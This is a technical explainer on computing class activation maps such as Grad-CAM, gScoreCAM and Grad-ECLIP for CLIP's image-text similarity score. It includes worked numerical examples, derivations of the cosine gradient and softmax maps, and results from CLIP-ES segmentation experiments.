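# Grad-CAM, gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP: class activation maps for CLIP's image-text score

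## What is a class activation map, and what takes the place of the class in CLIP?

A class activation map is a heat map over an image that shows how much each part of the image contributed to the score a neural network gave to a class such as "dog". *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, scores the similarity between any image and any text, and has no fixed list of classes. Developers use it for image search and classification, and as a component of larger systems, including image generators.

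Several methods apply class activation maps to CLIP, all starting from the same basic procedure. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used gradients to make class activation maps work for many more kinds of network. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one number inside the network changes. Grad-CAM predates CLIP but can take CLIP's score as its target. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues) and *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) present methods designed for CLIP.

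### Channels and the weighted sum

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a grid, coarser than the image, with a list of numbers at every position. Each number in the list belongs to one channel, and one channel's values across the grid form its activation map. Roughly, a channel takes high values where some visual pattern occurs, so its activation map shows where in the image the pattern is.

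Suppose a photograph has a dog on the left, a cat on the right and grass along the bottom, and a layer has three channels, each a two-by-two grid. For the class "dog", the first channel has a weight of 1, the second −1 and the third 0.5, since dogs often stand on grass. The heat map is the weighted sum of the channels at each position.

| Position | Channel 1 (dog fur) | Channel 2 (cat ears) | Channel 3 (grass) | Weighted sum for "dog" | With negatives set to zero |
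|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Real channels are rarely this simple. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP's channels respond to a wide variety of things, including written words in the picture.

In general form, with $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k$ for the channel weight, the heat map is

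$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Not every method includes that last step. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only the features that raise the score, and because negative positions probably belong to other classes in the image (the cat, in the example). Without it, they found, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. To lay the result over the photograph, software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation. The smooth blobs in published heat maps come from this enlargement, and the underlying information is no finer than the grid.

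Methods in this family differ mainly in where they get the weights. The original method, CAM, uses weights already in the classifier, so it doesn't need to compute them. Grad-CAM derives them from gradients, and ScoreCAM, which gScoreCAM builds on, derives them from the scores of masked copies of the image.

### The original CAM

The classifiers that Zhou and colleagues used end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each activation map by its average, a single number per channel. One linear layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight $w^c_k$, specific to class $c$ and channel $k$, and adds up the products to give the class score $S_c$. With $Z$ for the number of grid positions,

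$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form changes only the order of the two sums. The inner sum gives a value for each position, and these values are the class activation map. Their average is exactly the class score. In the example, the three channels average 1.5, 1 and 1, so the score for "dog" is 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and the four entries of the weighted sum (4, −3, 3 and 0) also average 1. The map therefore breaks the score down exactly by position in the last grid of features. The original CAM does not set negative values to zero, which would break this equality by raising the average to 1.75. It also uses the classifier's weights unchanged, so a channel can count against a class. Chen and colleagues write the CAM formula with a softmax over the weights, which makes them all positive, but the formula of Zhou and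 colleagues has no such step.

The sums can be swapped only because of the pooling. Averaging treats every position alike, so one weight per channel applies to the whole grid, and there is no nonlinear step between the grid and the score. Many classifiers of the time instead ended in several fully connected layers, which give each position of each channel its own weights and apply further nonlinear steps, so no single number links a channel to a class.

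Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild their networks for this reason. They replaced the fully connected layers of three well-known classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, with global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million labelled images. In most cases classification error rose by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. They also removed some late convolutional layers to get a finer grid. The modified GoogLeNet, with a 14 by 14 grid, had a localization error of 43.0% on the ImageNet validation images (counting its top five predictions), against 49.3% for the original, which they attributed to the original's coarser 7 by 7 grid. The networks were trained on class labels alone, with no information about where the objects were.

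### The CLIP score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two separate networks. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$S(I,T) = \frac{E_I \cdot E_T}{\lVert E_I\rVert\,\lVert E_T\rVert}$$

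Here $E_I$ is the image embedding and $E_T$ is the text embedding. The numerator multiplies the embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1.

OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the scores of the true pairs and lowered those of all other combinations. It converted the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Before the softmax, training multiplied every score by a common factor, because with plain cosines the right text would get a probability of only about 0.02% even if it scored 1 and each of the 32,767 wrong texts scored −1. The factor started at about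 14 (1 divided by 0.07) and was learned along with the rest of the network. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Since all pairs share the factor, it doesn't affect which of several texts fits an image best. The CLIP score is the cosine before this multiplication.

A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the text with the highest score. The text embedding then takes the place of the weights $w^c_k$ in an ordinary classifier, which is why Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as synthesizing a linear classifier. The text doesn't have to name a class, and each text gives its own map of an image. Zhao and colleagues made maps of the same photograph for "holding" and for "standing", and a whole caption can also be used.

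CLIP's two encoders do not exchange information before the final cosine similarity, so the image encoder produces the same activation maps for an image whatever the text is. If a method combines those maps into one heat map for "dog" and another for "frisbee", the two heat maps differ only because the method weights the activation maps differently.

### Attention

CLIP exists with two kinds of image encoder, and both use attention, an operation by which one vector collects information from a set of vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the standard definition. Learned matrices turn each vector in the set into two new ones, a key and a value, and turn the collecting vector into a query. The query resembles a search term, the keys resemble the labels on a row of files, and the values are what the files contain. The dot product of the query with each key measures how well the two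 match. Dividing by the square root of the key length $d$ keeps these numbers moderate, a softmax turns them into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The softmax exaggerates differences. With two positions whose scaled matches are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12; with 4 and 0 they are 0.98 and 0.02. In practice an attention layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and the layer joins the heads' outputs at the end.

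### The two kinds of image encoder

One kind of CLIP image encoder is a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. An ordinary ResNet ends in global average pooling, so the original CAM would work on it. Radford and colleagues replaced that layer with attention pooling, which *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes in detail. In RN50x16, one of the larger versions, the last convolutional layer gives a grid of 12 by 12 positions with 3,072 channels. The network treats this grid as 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. It puts their average in front as an additional vector, then adds to each of the 145 vectors a learned vector that marks its position. In the attention layer that follows, the query comes from the averaged vector, and the network keeps only the output for that vector, which becomes the image embedding.

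The other kind is the vision transformer (ViT), which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. Its only convolution is the step that cuts the image into squares. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $HW/P^2$ squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels, and a linear projection turns each into a vector, its patch token. ViT-B/32 uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patch tokens. Each has 768 dimensions, which serve as the channels. The network then adds a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image. In each of twelve layers, attention passes information between all 50 tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. At the end, CLIP normalizes and projects the class token to obtain the image embedding, and discards the patch tokens.

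The two designs also differ slightly in how closely a grid position corresponds to a place in the image. Convolutions work on neighbouring positions, so a ResNet's features stay closely tied to their place in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that attention in a ViT reaches across the whole image from the first layer, so the patch token for one square can hold information about another.

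### Why the original CAM has no weights to take from CLIP

CAM needs a fixed weight between each channel of the last grid and the score. CLIP does have a set of weights at the end, the text embedding, but they apply to the entries of the image embedding, and in the ResNets attention pooling stands between these and the grid. Bu and Gandelsman write the image embedding as a sum over heads and positions, which makes the obstacle visible. Leaving aside the position vectors, the averaged vector and the division by the lengths of the embeddings, channel $k$ at position $i$ contributes

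$$A^k_i \sum_h a^h_i\,\big(W^h_k \cdot E_T\big)$$

to the score, where $a^h_i$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $i$, and $W^h_k$ is the direction in which that head moves the embedding when channel $k$ is active. The original CAM would have $A^k_i w_k$ here. If all heads spread their attention evenly over the grid, the attention weights would be a constant, the sum over heads would shrink to one number per channel, and CAM would work again. In fact the attention weights vary with the position, the head and the image.

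Bu and Gandelsman tested how much the heads matter in RN50x16. When they replaced each channel's contribution to the image embedding with its best approximation along a single direction, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy did not fall when they allowed a separate direction for each combination of channel and head. Each channel therefore changes the embedding along nearly, but not exactly, one direction, and even where the direction is fixed, the size of the change depends on attention.

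The mismatch is clearer in a ViT. The embedding comes from the class token, a single vector without a grid, so the final patch tokens don't affect the score. Chen and colleagues therefore found zero gradients at those tokens and took their 7 by 7 activation maps from the second-to-last layer instead. Zhao and colleagues worked inside the last attention layer, where the class token still collects values from every position of the grid.

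## How is Grad-CAM computed from an image-text score?

Grad-CAM replaces the classifier weights of the original CAM with gradients, so it doesn't need a linear layer next to the grid. Its target can be any single number that the network computes differentiably from the activation maps. Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used the score of a class, but they noted that the score of a word in a caption or of an answer to a question about the image would also work. CLIP's image-text score can be the target too.

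### The procedure

1. CLIP processes the image and the text once. The program stores the score $S$ and the activation maps $A^k$ of a chosen layer.
2. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works back from the score to that layer. It gives a gradient $\partial S/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every channel at every position.
3. The program averages each channel's gradients over the $Z$ positions of the grid. This average is the channel weight $w_k$.
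4. It multiplies each activation map by its channel weight and adds up the results.
5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero.
6. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

If every value of channel $k$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the score changes by about $Z w_k \varepsilon$, where $w_k$ is the channel's weight. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization of the network, because it treats everything between the grid and the score as a weighted sum. This is accurate for small changes, but step 4 multiplies the weight by the whole activation, which may be large, so the heat map only estimates what each position contributes.

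For the networks of the original CAM, the estimate is exact. The score in these networks depends only on the average of each activation map, so the gradient for channel $k$ is the same at every position and equals the classifier weight divided by $Z$. In the example with the dog, the cat and the grass, Grad-CAM gives the weights 0.25, −0.25 and 0.125 instead of 1, −1 and 0.5. The map has the same shape but a quarter of the height, and this difference disappears when software scales the map for display.

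Selvaraju and colleagues tried other ways of turning the gradients into weights. They measured localization error on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest region above 15% of the map's maximum. Averaging the gradients gave an error of 59.65%, and taking their maximum gave 59.96%. Averaging their absolute values gave a slightly lower error of 58.19%, but the maps looked a little worse. They also warned that most ImageNet images show only one class, so this test barely penalizes a map that also marks other objects.

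### An example on a small grid

Suppose the layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid. Channel 1 has the value 4 at the top left, where there is a dog, and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 has the value 1 everywhere. For the text "dog", backpropagation gives channel 1 a gradient of 1.1 at the top left and 0.3 at each of the other positions, for an average of 0.5. Channel 2 has gradients of −0.1 at the top left and −0.5 at each of the other positions, for an average of −0.4. These averages are the channel weights. The table shows the resulting map and the map for a different text, whose weights are 0.1 and −0.5.

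| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum with weights 0.5 and −0.4 | After ReLU | Sum with weights 0.1 and −0.5 | After ReLU | Scaled without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the weights 0.5 and −0.4, only the top left remains. With 0.1 and −0.5, every sum is negative and ReLU leaves a blank map. The last column shows the result of skipping ReLU and applying min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value from every position and divides by the range. The top left gets a value of 1, although its sum was negative. After scaling, this map is identical to the one for "dog", so a viewer can't tell whether the marked position raises the score or lowers it less than the others do.

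Channel 2 adds the same amount to every position, so it contains no information about location. But it shifts the whole map up or down, and because ReLU sets negative values to zero, this shift determines whether the map is blank. The blank map therefore doesn't prove that the positions are alike, nor does the scaled map prove that any of them supports the text.

Removing ReLU raised the localization error from 59.65% to 74.98% in the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. Whether ReLU helps as much with CLIP depends on where CLIP's negative weights come from, and one source is the cosine similarity.

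### The gradient of the cosine

Backpropagation from the CLIP score reaches the image embedding first. The text affects the gradients only here, because the layers further back are all part of the image encoder.

Let $u = E_I/\lVert E_I\rVert$ and $t = E_T/\lVert E_T\rVert$ be the two embeddings scaled to length 1. The score is then $E_I\cdot t$ divided by $\lVert E_I\rVert$. Both factors depend on $E_I$, so the product rule gives two terms. The gradient of $E_I\cdot t$ is $t$, and the gradient of $1/\lVert E_I\rVert$ is $-u/\lVert E_I\rVert^2$. Since $E_I\cdot t = S\,\lVert E_I\rVert$, the sum simplifies:

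$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial E_I} = \frac{t}{\lVert E_I\rVert} - \frac{(E_I\cdot t)\,u}{\lVert E_I\rVert^2} = \frac{t - S\,u}{\lVert E_I\rVert}$$

The vector $S\,u$ is the part of the text direction that lies along the image embedding. Subtracting it leaves a vector at right angles to the image embedding. This fits the geometry, because turning the embedding can change its angle to the text but lengthening it cannot.

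For example, if the image embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the text embedding is (1, 0), then the unit vector $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 0.6. The gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding is (1 − 0.36, 0 − 0.48)/5, or (0.128, −0.096). Raising the first entry of the image embedding turns it towards the text embedding, while raising the second turns it away, even though the second entry of the text embedding is zero.

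The subtraction can reverse the sign of a channel's effect on the score. If a small increase in a channel moves the image embedding in direction $d$, the score changes in proportion to $t\cdot d - S\,(u\cdot d)$. For $d$ = (0.5, 1), this is 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.1 = −0.16, so the channel lowers the score even though it moves the embedding partly towards the text. It moves the embedding more strongly in the direction the embedding already had.

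With the plain dot product $E_I\cdot E_T$ as the target, this channel would have a positive gradient. The two targets therefore produce heat maps that differ in more than scale. The division by $\lVert E_I\rVert$, however, affects every channel equally and has no effect once the software scales the map. Zhao and colleagues used the cosine for their Grad-CAM maps of CLIP.

### The layer in a ResNet

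For both kinds of image encoder, Chen and colleagues chose the usable layer closest to the score. In CLIP's ResNets, this is the output of the last ReLU before attention pooling. In RN50x4, which is smaller than RN50x16, this layer has 2,560 channels on a 9 by 9 grid. The ReLU makes every activation zero or positive, so a channel can lower the sum at a position only if its weight is negative.

A change at one position of this grid affects the image embedding through the value that attention pooling takes from that position. It also changes the attention weights, through both the position's key and the query, which is computed from the averaged vector. The effect through the value is stronger where a head's attention weight is larger, so the gradients of one channel generally differ across the grid.

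Averaging removes this difference. Write $g$ for the gradient of the cosine with respect to the image embedding, and use the earlier notation in which $a^h_i$ is the attention weight of head $h$ at position $i$ and $W^h_k$ is the direction in which that head moves the embedding for channel $k$. If the attention weights stay fixed, each position's own value gives channel $k$ a gradient of $\sum_h a^h_i\,(W^h_k\cdot g)$. The averaged vector takes a share of the attention too, but it passes that share back evenly to all positions. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so the average over the grid is

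$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h W^h_k\cdot g$$

The attention weights no longer appear in the expression, so the channel weights hardly depend on where the heads concentrate their attention in a particular image. Apart from the grid's effect on attention itself, Grad-CAM gives each channel the weight it would have, for the same $g$, if every head spread its attention evenly. This is the condition under which the original CAM would work on CLIP.

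### The layer in a vision transformer

In a ViT, Grad-CAM gives a blank heat map for every image and text when it is applied to the layer closest to the score. The final patch tokens do not affect the score, so their gradients are zero, and so are all the channel weights.

One block earlier, the patch tokens still matter. Call the tokens that leave the second-to-last block of ViT-B/32 $y_{\mathrm{cls}}$ and $y_1, \dots, y_{49}$. In the last block, the class token first becomes

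$$y_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

up to a linear projection and the division into heads, with the sum running over all 50 tokens. After that, the block's small network processes it. The value $v_i$ and the key behind the attention weight $a_i$ both come from $y_i$. A change in a patch token therefore reaches the class token through the last attention layer, and it reaches the score by no other route.

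To apply Grad-CAM, a program has to turn this row of tokens into a grid. It removes the class token, which doesn't correspond to any place in the image. The other 49 tokens are in reading order, so the first seven form the top row, the next seven form the second row, and so on. The result is a 7 by 7 grid with 768 channels, which the program can treat like the output of a convolution. The code in *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* does the same for a ViT with 145 tokens, which gives a 12 by 12 grid.

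Unlike convolutional feature maps taken after a ReLU, these tokens can have negative values. A negative channel weight multiplied by a negative activation adds to the map, so a position can have a high value on the map because some channel is negative there.

Published implementations take their activation maps from slightly different points. Chen and Zhao and their colleagues applied Grad-CAM to CLIP, and so did Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), who used it in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* to divide images into labelled regions.

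| Implementation | Image encoder | Where the activation maps come from | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | RN50x16 | Last ReLU before attention pooling | 12 by 12 |
| Chen and colleagues | RN50x4 | Last ReLU before attention pooling | 9 by 9 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | Output of the second-to-last block | 7 by 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Output of the second-to-last block | 14 by 14 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels |
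| Lin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Tokens before the last self-attention layer | Depends on the image, which keeps its original size |

The three ViT implementations take nearly the same tokens, but they can differ in whether they take them before or after the normalization step that precedes each block's attention layer. Normalization brings all tokens to a similar scale, so a patch token with unusually large values stands out less in the map if the program takes the tokens after this step. The size of the squares makes a more visible difference. ViT-B/16 cuts the same image into four times as many squares as ViT-B/32, and Lin and colleagues get still finer grids from larger images, such as 30 by 20 for a photograph of 480 by 320 pixels.

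The preference for late layers comes from work on classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successive layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that localization was worse in layers further from the output. In a ResNet with 200 layers, the maps located a cat and a dog correctly throughout the last set of blocks, which share one grid size, but failed in earlier sets with finer grids. They reasoned that late convolutional layers represent whole objects and parts while retaining spatial information. This reasoning applies more readily to CLIP's ResNets than to its ViTs, where attention has mixed information from the whole image many times before the second-to-last block. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from that block often marked points unrelated to the text.

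### Raw score or softmax

So far the target has been the CLIP score $S$ of one text. To classify an image, many programs instead compute either the score multiplied by CLIP's learned factor or the softmax probabilities of several scores. Multiplying the score doesn't change the final map. If the target is $\tau S$, with $\tau$ a positive constant, the gradients, channel weights and heat map are all multiplied by $\tau$, and scaling the map to a fixed range removes this factor. The same is true of any increasing function of $S$ alone, because its slope is a single positive number for the whole image.

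A softmax is different because it involves the other texts. The probability of text 1 is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\tau S_1}}{\sum_j e^{\tau S_j}}$$

Its derivative with respect to its own score $S_1$ is $\tau p_1(1-p_1)$, and its derivative with respect to another score $S_j$ is $-\tau p_1 p_j$. By the chain rule, its gradient at any value $A$ in the grid is

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial A} = \tau p_1\Big[(1-p_1)\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial A} - \sum_{j\neq 1} p_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial A}\Big]$$

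The gradients of the other texts enter with a minus sign, each in proportion to its probability. Averaging over positions and summing over channels preserve this relation, so it also holds for the maps before ReLU. Let $M_j$ be the map of text $j$ at that stage. The probabilities of the other texts add up to $1-p_1$, which gives

$$M = \tau p_1(1-p_1)\Big[M_1 - \sum_{j\neq 1}\frac{p_j}{1-p_1}\,M_j\Big]$$

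The softmax map is therefore the text's own map minus a weighted average of the other texts' maps, all multiplied by one number. With only two texts it becomes

$$M = \tau p_1 p_2\,(M_1 - M_2)$$

Up to a scale factor, this is the map of the score difference $S_1 - S_2$. The map for text 2 is the same with the sign reversed, so after ReLU no grid position can be positive in both maps.

In the small example, the weights 0.1 and −0.5 gave a map with −0.1 at the top left and −0.5 elsewhere, which ReLU left blank. Suppose a second text, "grass", has the weights 0 and −0.5, so its map is −0.5 everywhere. Subtracting this map from the first leaves 0.4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, so the dog reappears after ReLU. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, including the −0.5 from channel 2 that had pushed the whole first map below zero.

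Inside a softmax, CLIP's learned factor affects the map once there are three or more texts, because it sets how much each of the other texts counts in the subtraction. If two of them score 0.25 and 0.23, a factor of 100 gives the closer match about 7.4 times the weight of the other, while a factor of 1 weights them almost equally. The factor also affects the size of the gradients. If "dog" scores 0.30 and "cat" 0.20, a factor of 100 makes the probability of "cat" about 0.00005, and the whole map shrinks by a similar proportion. Scaling the map restores its range unless the computer rounds the gradients to zero.

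A map of the raw score for "boat" estimates which positions raise the match with "boat". A softmax map estimates which positions favour "boat" over the other texts on the list, so it changes when someone adds a text. Water that raises the score for "boat" would show in the raw map, but may disappear from the softmax map once "water" is on the list. Removing the water makes the map better for finding the boat, but leaves out the water's effect on the CLIP score.

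### The softmax target in CLIP-ES

Lin and colleagues introduced the softmax target to address this kind of confusion. Their system, CLIP-ES, is for weakly supervised semantic segmentation, in which a program learns to assign a class to every pixel from images labeled only with the classes they contain. CLIP-ES uses Grad-CAM maps from CLIP as initial estimates of the regions, and the refined maps are then used to train an ordinary segmentation network. Lin and colleagues noticed that the maps mixed up objects that often appear together, such as boats and water or people and cows. They suspected that CLIP's training did little to separate such objects because one caption can mention several of them.

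They therefore computed a softmax over the texts for the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard dataset for this task. They then added 25 texts for common backgrounds, such as "grass", "sky", "river" and "railway". This took no retraining because CLIP accepts any text. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. The figures are for the maps before any refinement.

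| Source of the image embedding | Target | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, average of the patch tokens | Raw score | 49.4 |
| ViT-B/16, average of the patch tokens | Softmax over the 20 classes | 53.3 |
| ViT-B/16, average of the patch tokens | Softmax over the classes and backgrounds | 58.6 |
| ViT-B/16, class token | Softmax over the classes and backgrounds | 43.8 |
| RN50 | Softmax over the classes and backgrounds | 38.2 |

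The softmax with background texts raised the result by 9.2 percentage points overall. The gains were largest where the confusion had been worst, at 22.8 points for boats and 13.7 points for trains, which had been confused with railway tracks under the raw score. These gains are consistent with the idea that subtracting the background texts' maps removes the background from the object's map.

Lin and colleagues achieved an even larger gain by changing the model. They replaced CLIP's own image embedding, which comes from the class token at the end of the network, with the average of the patch tokens, and this raised the result from 43.8% to 58.6%. They attribute the gain to the class token concentrating on the patches that matter most for describing the whole image, whereas an average weights all patches equally. This is a legitimate choice for segmentation, but the gradients then belong to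 a score that CLIP does not use and that OpenAI did not train it to produce, so the maps with the best results do not explain the CLIP score. Lin and colleagues compared the raw and softmax targets only with averaged patch tokens, so it remains unknown how much the softmax would improve maps of CLIP's own score.

The wording of the texts also affected the results. Maps for "person" tended to cover only the face, and replacing the word with "person with clothes, people, human" raised the result for that class from 43.6% to 51.6%. Lin and colleagues also compared 20 templates for the text around the class name and chose "a clean origami" followed by the name. This template had the lowest "sharpness", a measure that is high when CLIP gives one class in an image a much higher probability than the other classes present. Templates with lower sharpness generally gave better segmentation. Sharpness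 was 0.021 with the class token and 0.004 with the averaged patch tokens, which fits the difference between their results.

Most of the remaining improvement came from steps outside Grad-CAM. A refinement step spreads the values of each map between patches that attend to each other, but only within rectangles around the regions the map already marks. It raised mIoU from 58.6% to 70.8%, and a standard method for aligning regions with visible edges raised it to 75.0%. The segmentation network that Lin and colleagues trained on these regions reached 73.9% on the test images. Producing the regions for 10,582 images took 0.6 hours, compared with 6 to 77 hours for the three earlier methods they timed.

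Later papers on the same task that build on or cite CLIP-ES include *Frozen CLIP* (2024), *Exploring CLIP's Dense Knowledge for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) and *DiCLIP* (2026), which combines CLIP with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. All three are meant to improve segmentation, not to explain the CLIP score more accurately.

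## Why does Grad-CAM locate objects poorly in CLIP?

Grad-CAM's maps for CLIP often miss the object that the text names. Chen and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the CLIP model RN50x16 with ImageNet-v2, whose photographs mostly show one central object. Boxes drawn from the maps scored 38.9%, while a fixed blob in the middle of every image scored 52.5%. To find out why, they examined the channel weights separately from the finished maps.

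### The quality of the channel weights

The measure first computes how well each channel overlaps the true object. For each threshold from 0 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, it takes the positions where the channel's activation map exceeds the threshold and computes their intersection over union with the object. The area under the resulting curve is the channel's overlap. The measure then multiplies each channel's overlap by its channel weight, adds up the products and averages the totals over all test images.

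Suppose one channel has an overlap of 0.10 with a dog and another has 0.02. Equal weights of 0.5 give a weighted overlap of 0.06, and putting all the weight on the first channel gives 0.10. The comparison is fair only if each method's weights add up to 1. Grad-CAM's weights don't, so Chen and colleagues dropped the negative ones and divided the rest by their total. They did the same for XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two later variants that use different formulas for the gradient weights.

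| Source of the weights | Weight quality | Total variation of the heat map (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0380 | 1745 ± 268 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0390 | 885 ± 484 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.0421 | 1090 ± 657 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0357 | 1500 ± 458 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.0881 | 1363 ± 391 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.0936 | 1301 ± 422 |

Equal channel weights don't depend on the text, yet Grad-CAM's positive weights locate objects only slightly better. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM, which weight channels by the CLIP scores of masked images, do more than twice as well.

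Chen and colleagues call Grad-CAM's 0.0390 an upper bound because the negative terms could only have lowered the sum. But a negative weight may also improve the map, for example by removing grass from the map for "dog" when it falls on a grass channel, and the measure doesn't count this benefit. The figures therefore show that Grad-CAM's positive weights often fall on the wrong channels, but they don't show how much the negative weights correct this. The low box score suggests that they don't correct it enough.

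### Negative weights and clean maps

About 47% of Grad-CAM's weights were negative. Chen and colleagues averaged its maps, taken before ReLU, over 4,000 random samples, and the average was negative at every position. The activations in this layer are never negative, so the negative values must come from the weights.

They don't say why so many weights are negative, but the cosine similarity offers an explanation. As before, let $g$ be the gradient of the score $S$ with respect to the image embedding $E_I$, and let $u$ and $t$ be the image and text embeddings scaled to length 1. Let $E_{\mathrm{even}}$ be the image embedding that CLIP would produce if every head spread its attention evenly over the grid. If the attention weights stay fixed, and leaving aside position vectors and constant terms, the values $M_i$ of the Grad-CAM map before ReLU add up to

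$$\sum_i M_i = g\cdot E_{\mathrm{even}} = \frac{t\cdot E_{\mathrm{even}} - S\,(u\cdot E_{\mathrm{even}})}{\lVert E_I\rVert}$$

If the attention is even, $E_{\mathrm{even}}$ equals $E_I$, and both terms in the numerator equal $S\lVert E_I\rVert$. The sum is then zero, because the positive and negative positions cancel however high the CLIP score is. In the classifiers of the original CAM, by contrast, a higher class score means a higher average on the map. CLIP's positions can cancel only if some channel weights are negative.

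With uneven attention, the sum can fall below zero. Suppose the score is 0.25, and $E_{\mathrm{even}}$ has a cosine of 0.20 with the text and 0.90 with the actual image embedding. The sum is then negative, because it has the same sign as 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.90 = −0.025. This happens when CLIP's attention improves the match with the text, which is plausible because OpenAI trained the attention layer to produce good matches. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

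ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so Grad-CAM marks only a small part of the image. This also explains its low total variation, a measure of noise that adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map. Grad-CAM had the lowest total variation of all the methods, at 885, although its weights were almost the worst. A blank map would have a total variation of zero but locate nothing, and Chen and colleagues likewise warn that low noise doesn't guarantee good localization.

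### Channels that respond to many things

Chen and colleagues suspect that CLIP's mixed channels, which respond to written words as well as objects, make its maps noisy. If one channel responds to both dogs and printed words, giving it a high weight for "dog" also highlights a sign in the background. In their example of how strongly writing can affect CLIP, the model gives "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% for a plain apple, but gives "iPod" 99.7% once the apple carries a paper label reading "iPod".

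The channels differ greatly in how well they locate an object. A random channel had an intersection over union of 0.145 with the target, while the best channel reached 0.76. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because finding the best of 3,072 channels requires knowing where the object is, and one of so many may fit by chance. Still, the grid seems to contain usable information about location, and the difficulty is choosing the right channels.

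Mixed channels can't be the whole explanation, because ScoreCAM uses the same 3,072 channels and has more than twice Grad-CAM's weight quality. It is also unclear whether CLIP's channels are more mixed than those of ordinary classifiers. *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) matched individual channels with common English words. The channels of CLIP's image encoder matched single words better than those of a network trained on ImageNet classes. However, the paper used CLIP itself to judge which images fit a word, which may have favoured CLIP's channels.

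### Gradients that differ between positions

Grad-CAM may also locate objects poorly because it averages each channel's gradients over all positions. This loses nothing under global average pooling, where a channel's gradient is the same at every position. Under attention pooling, a channel's effect on the score varies with how much attention each position gets, and averaging removes this variation.

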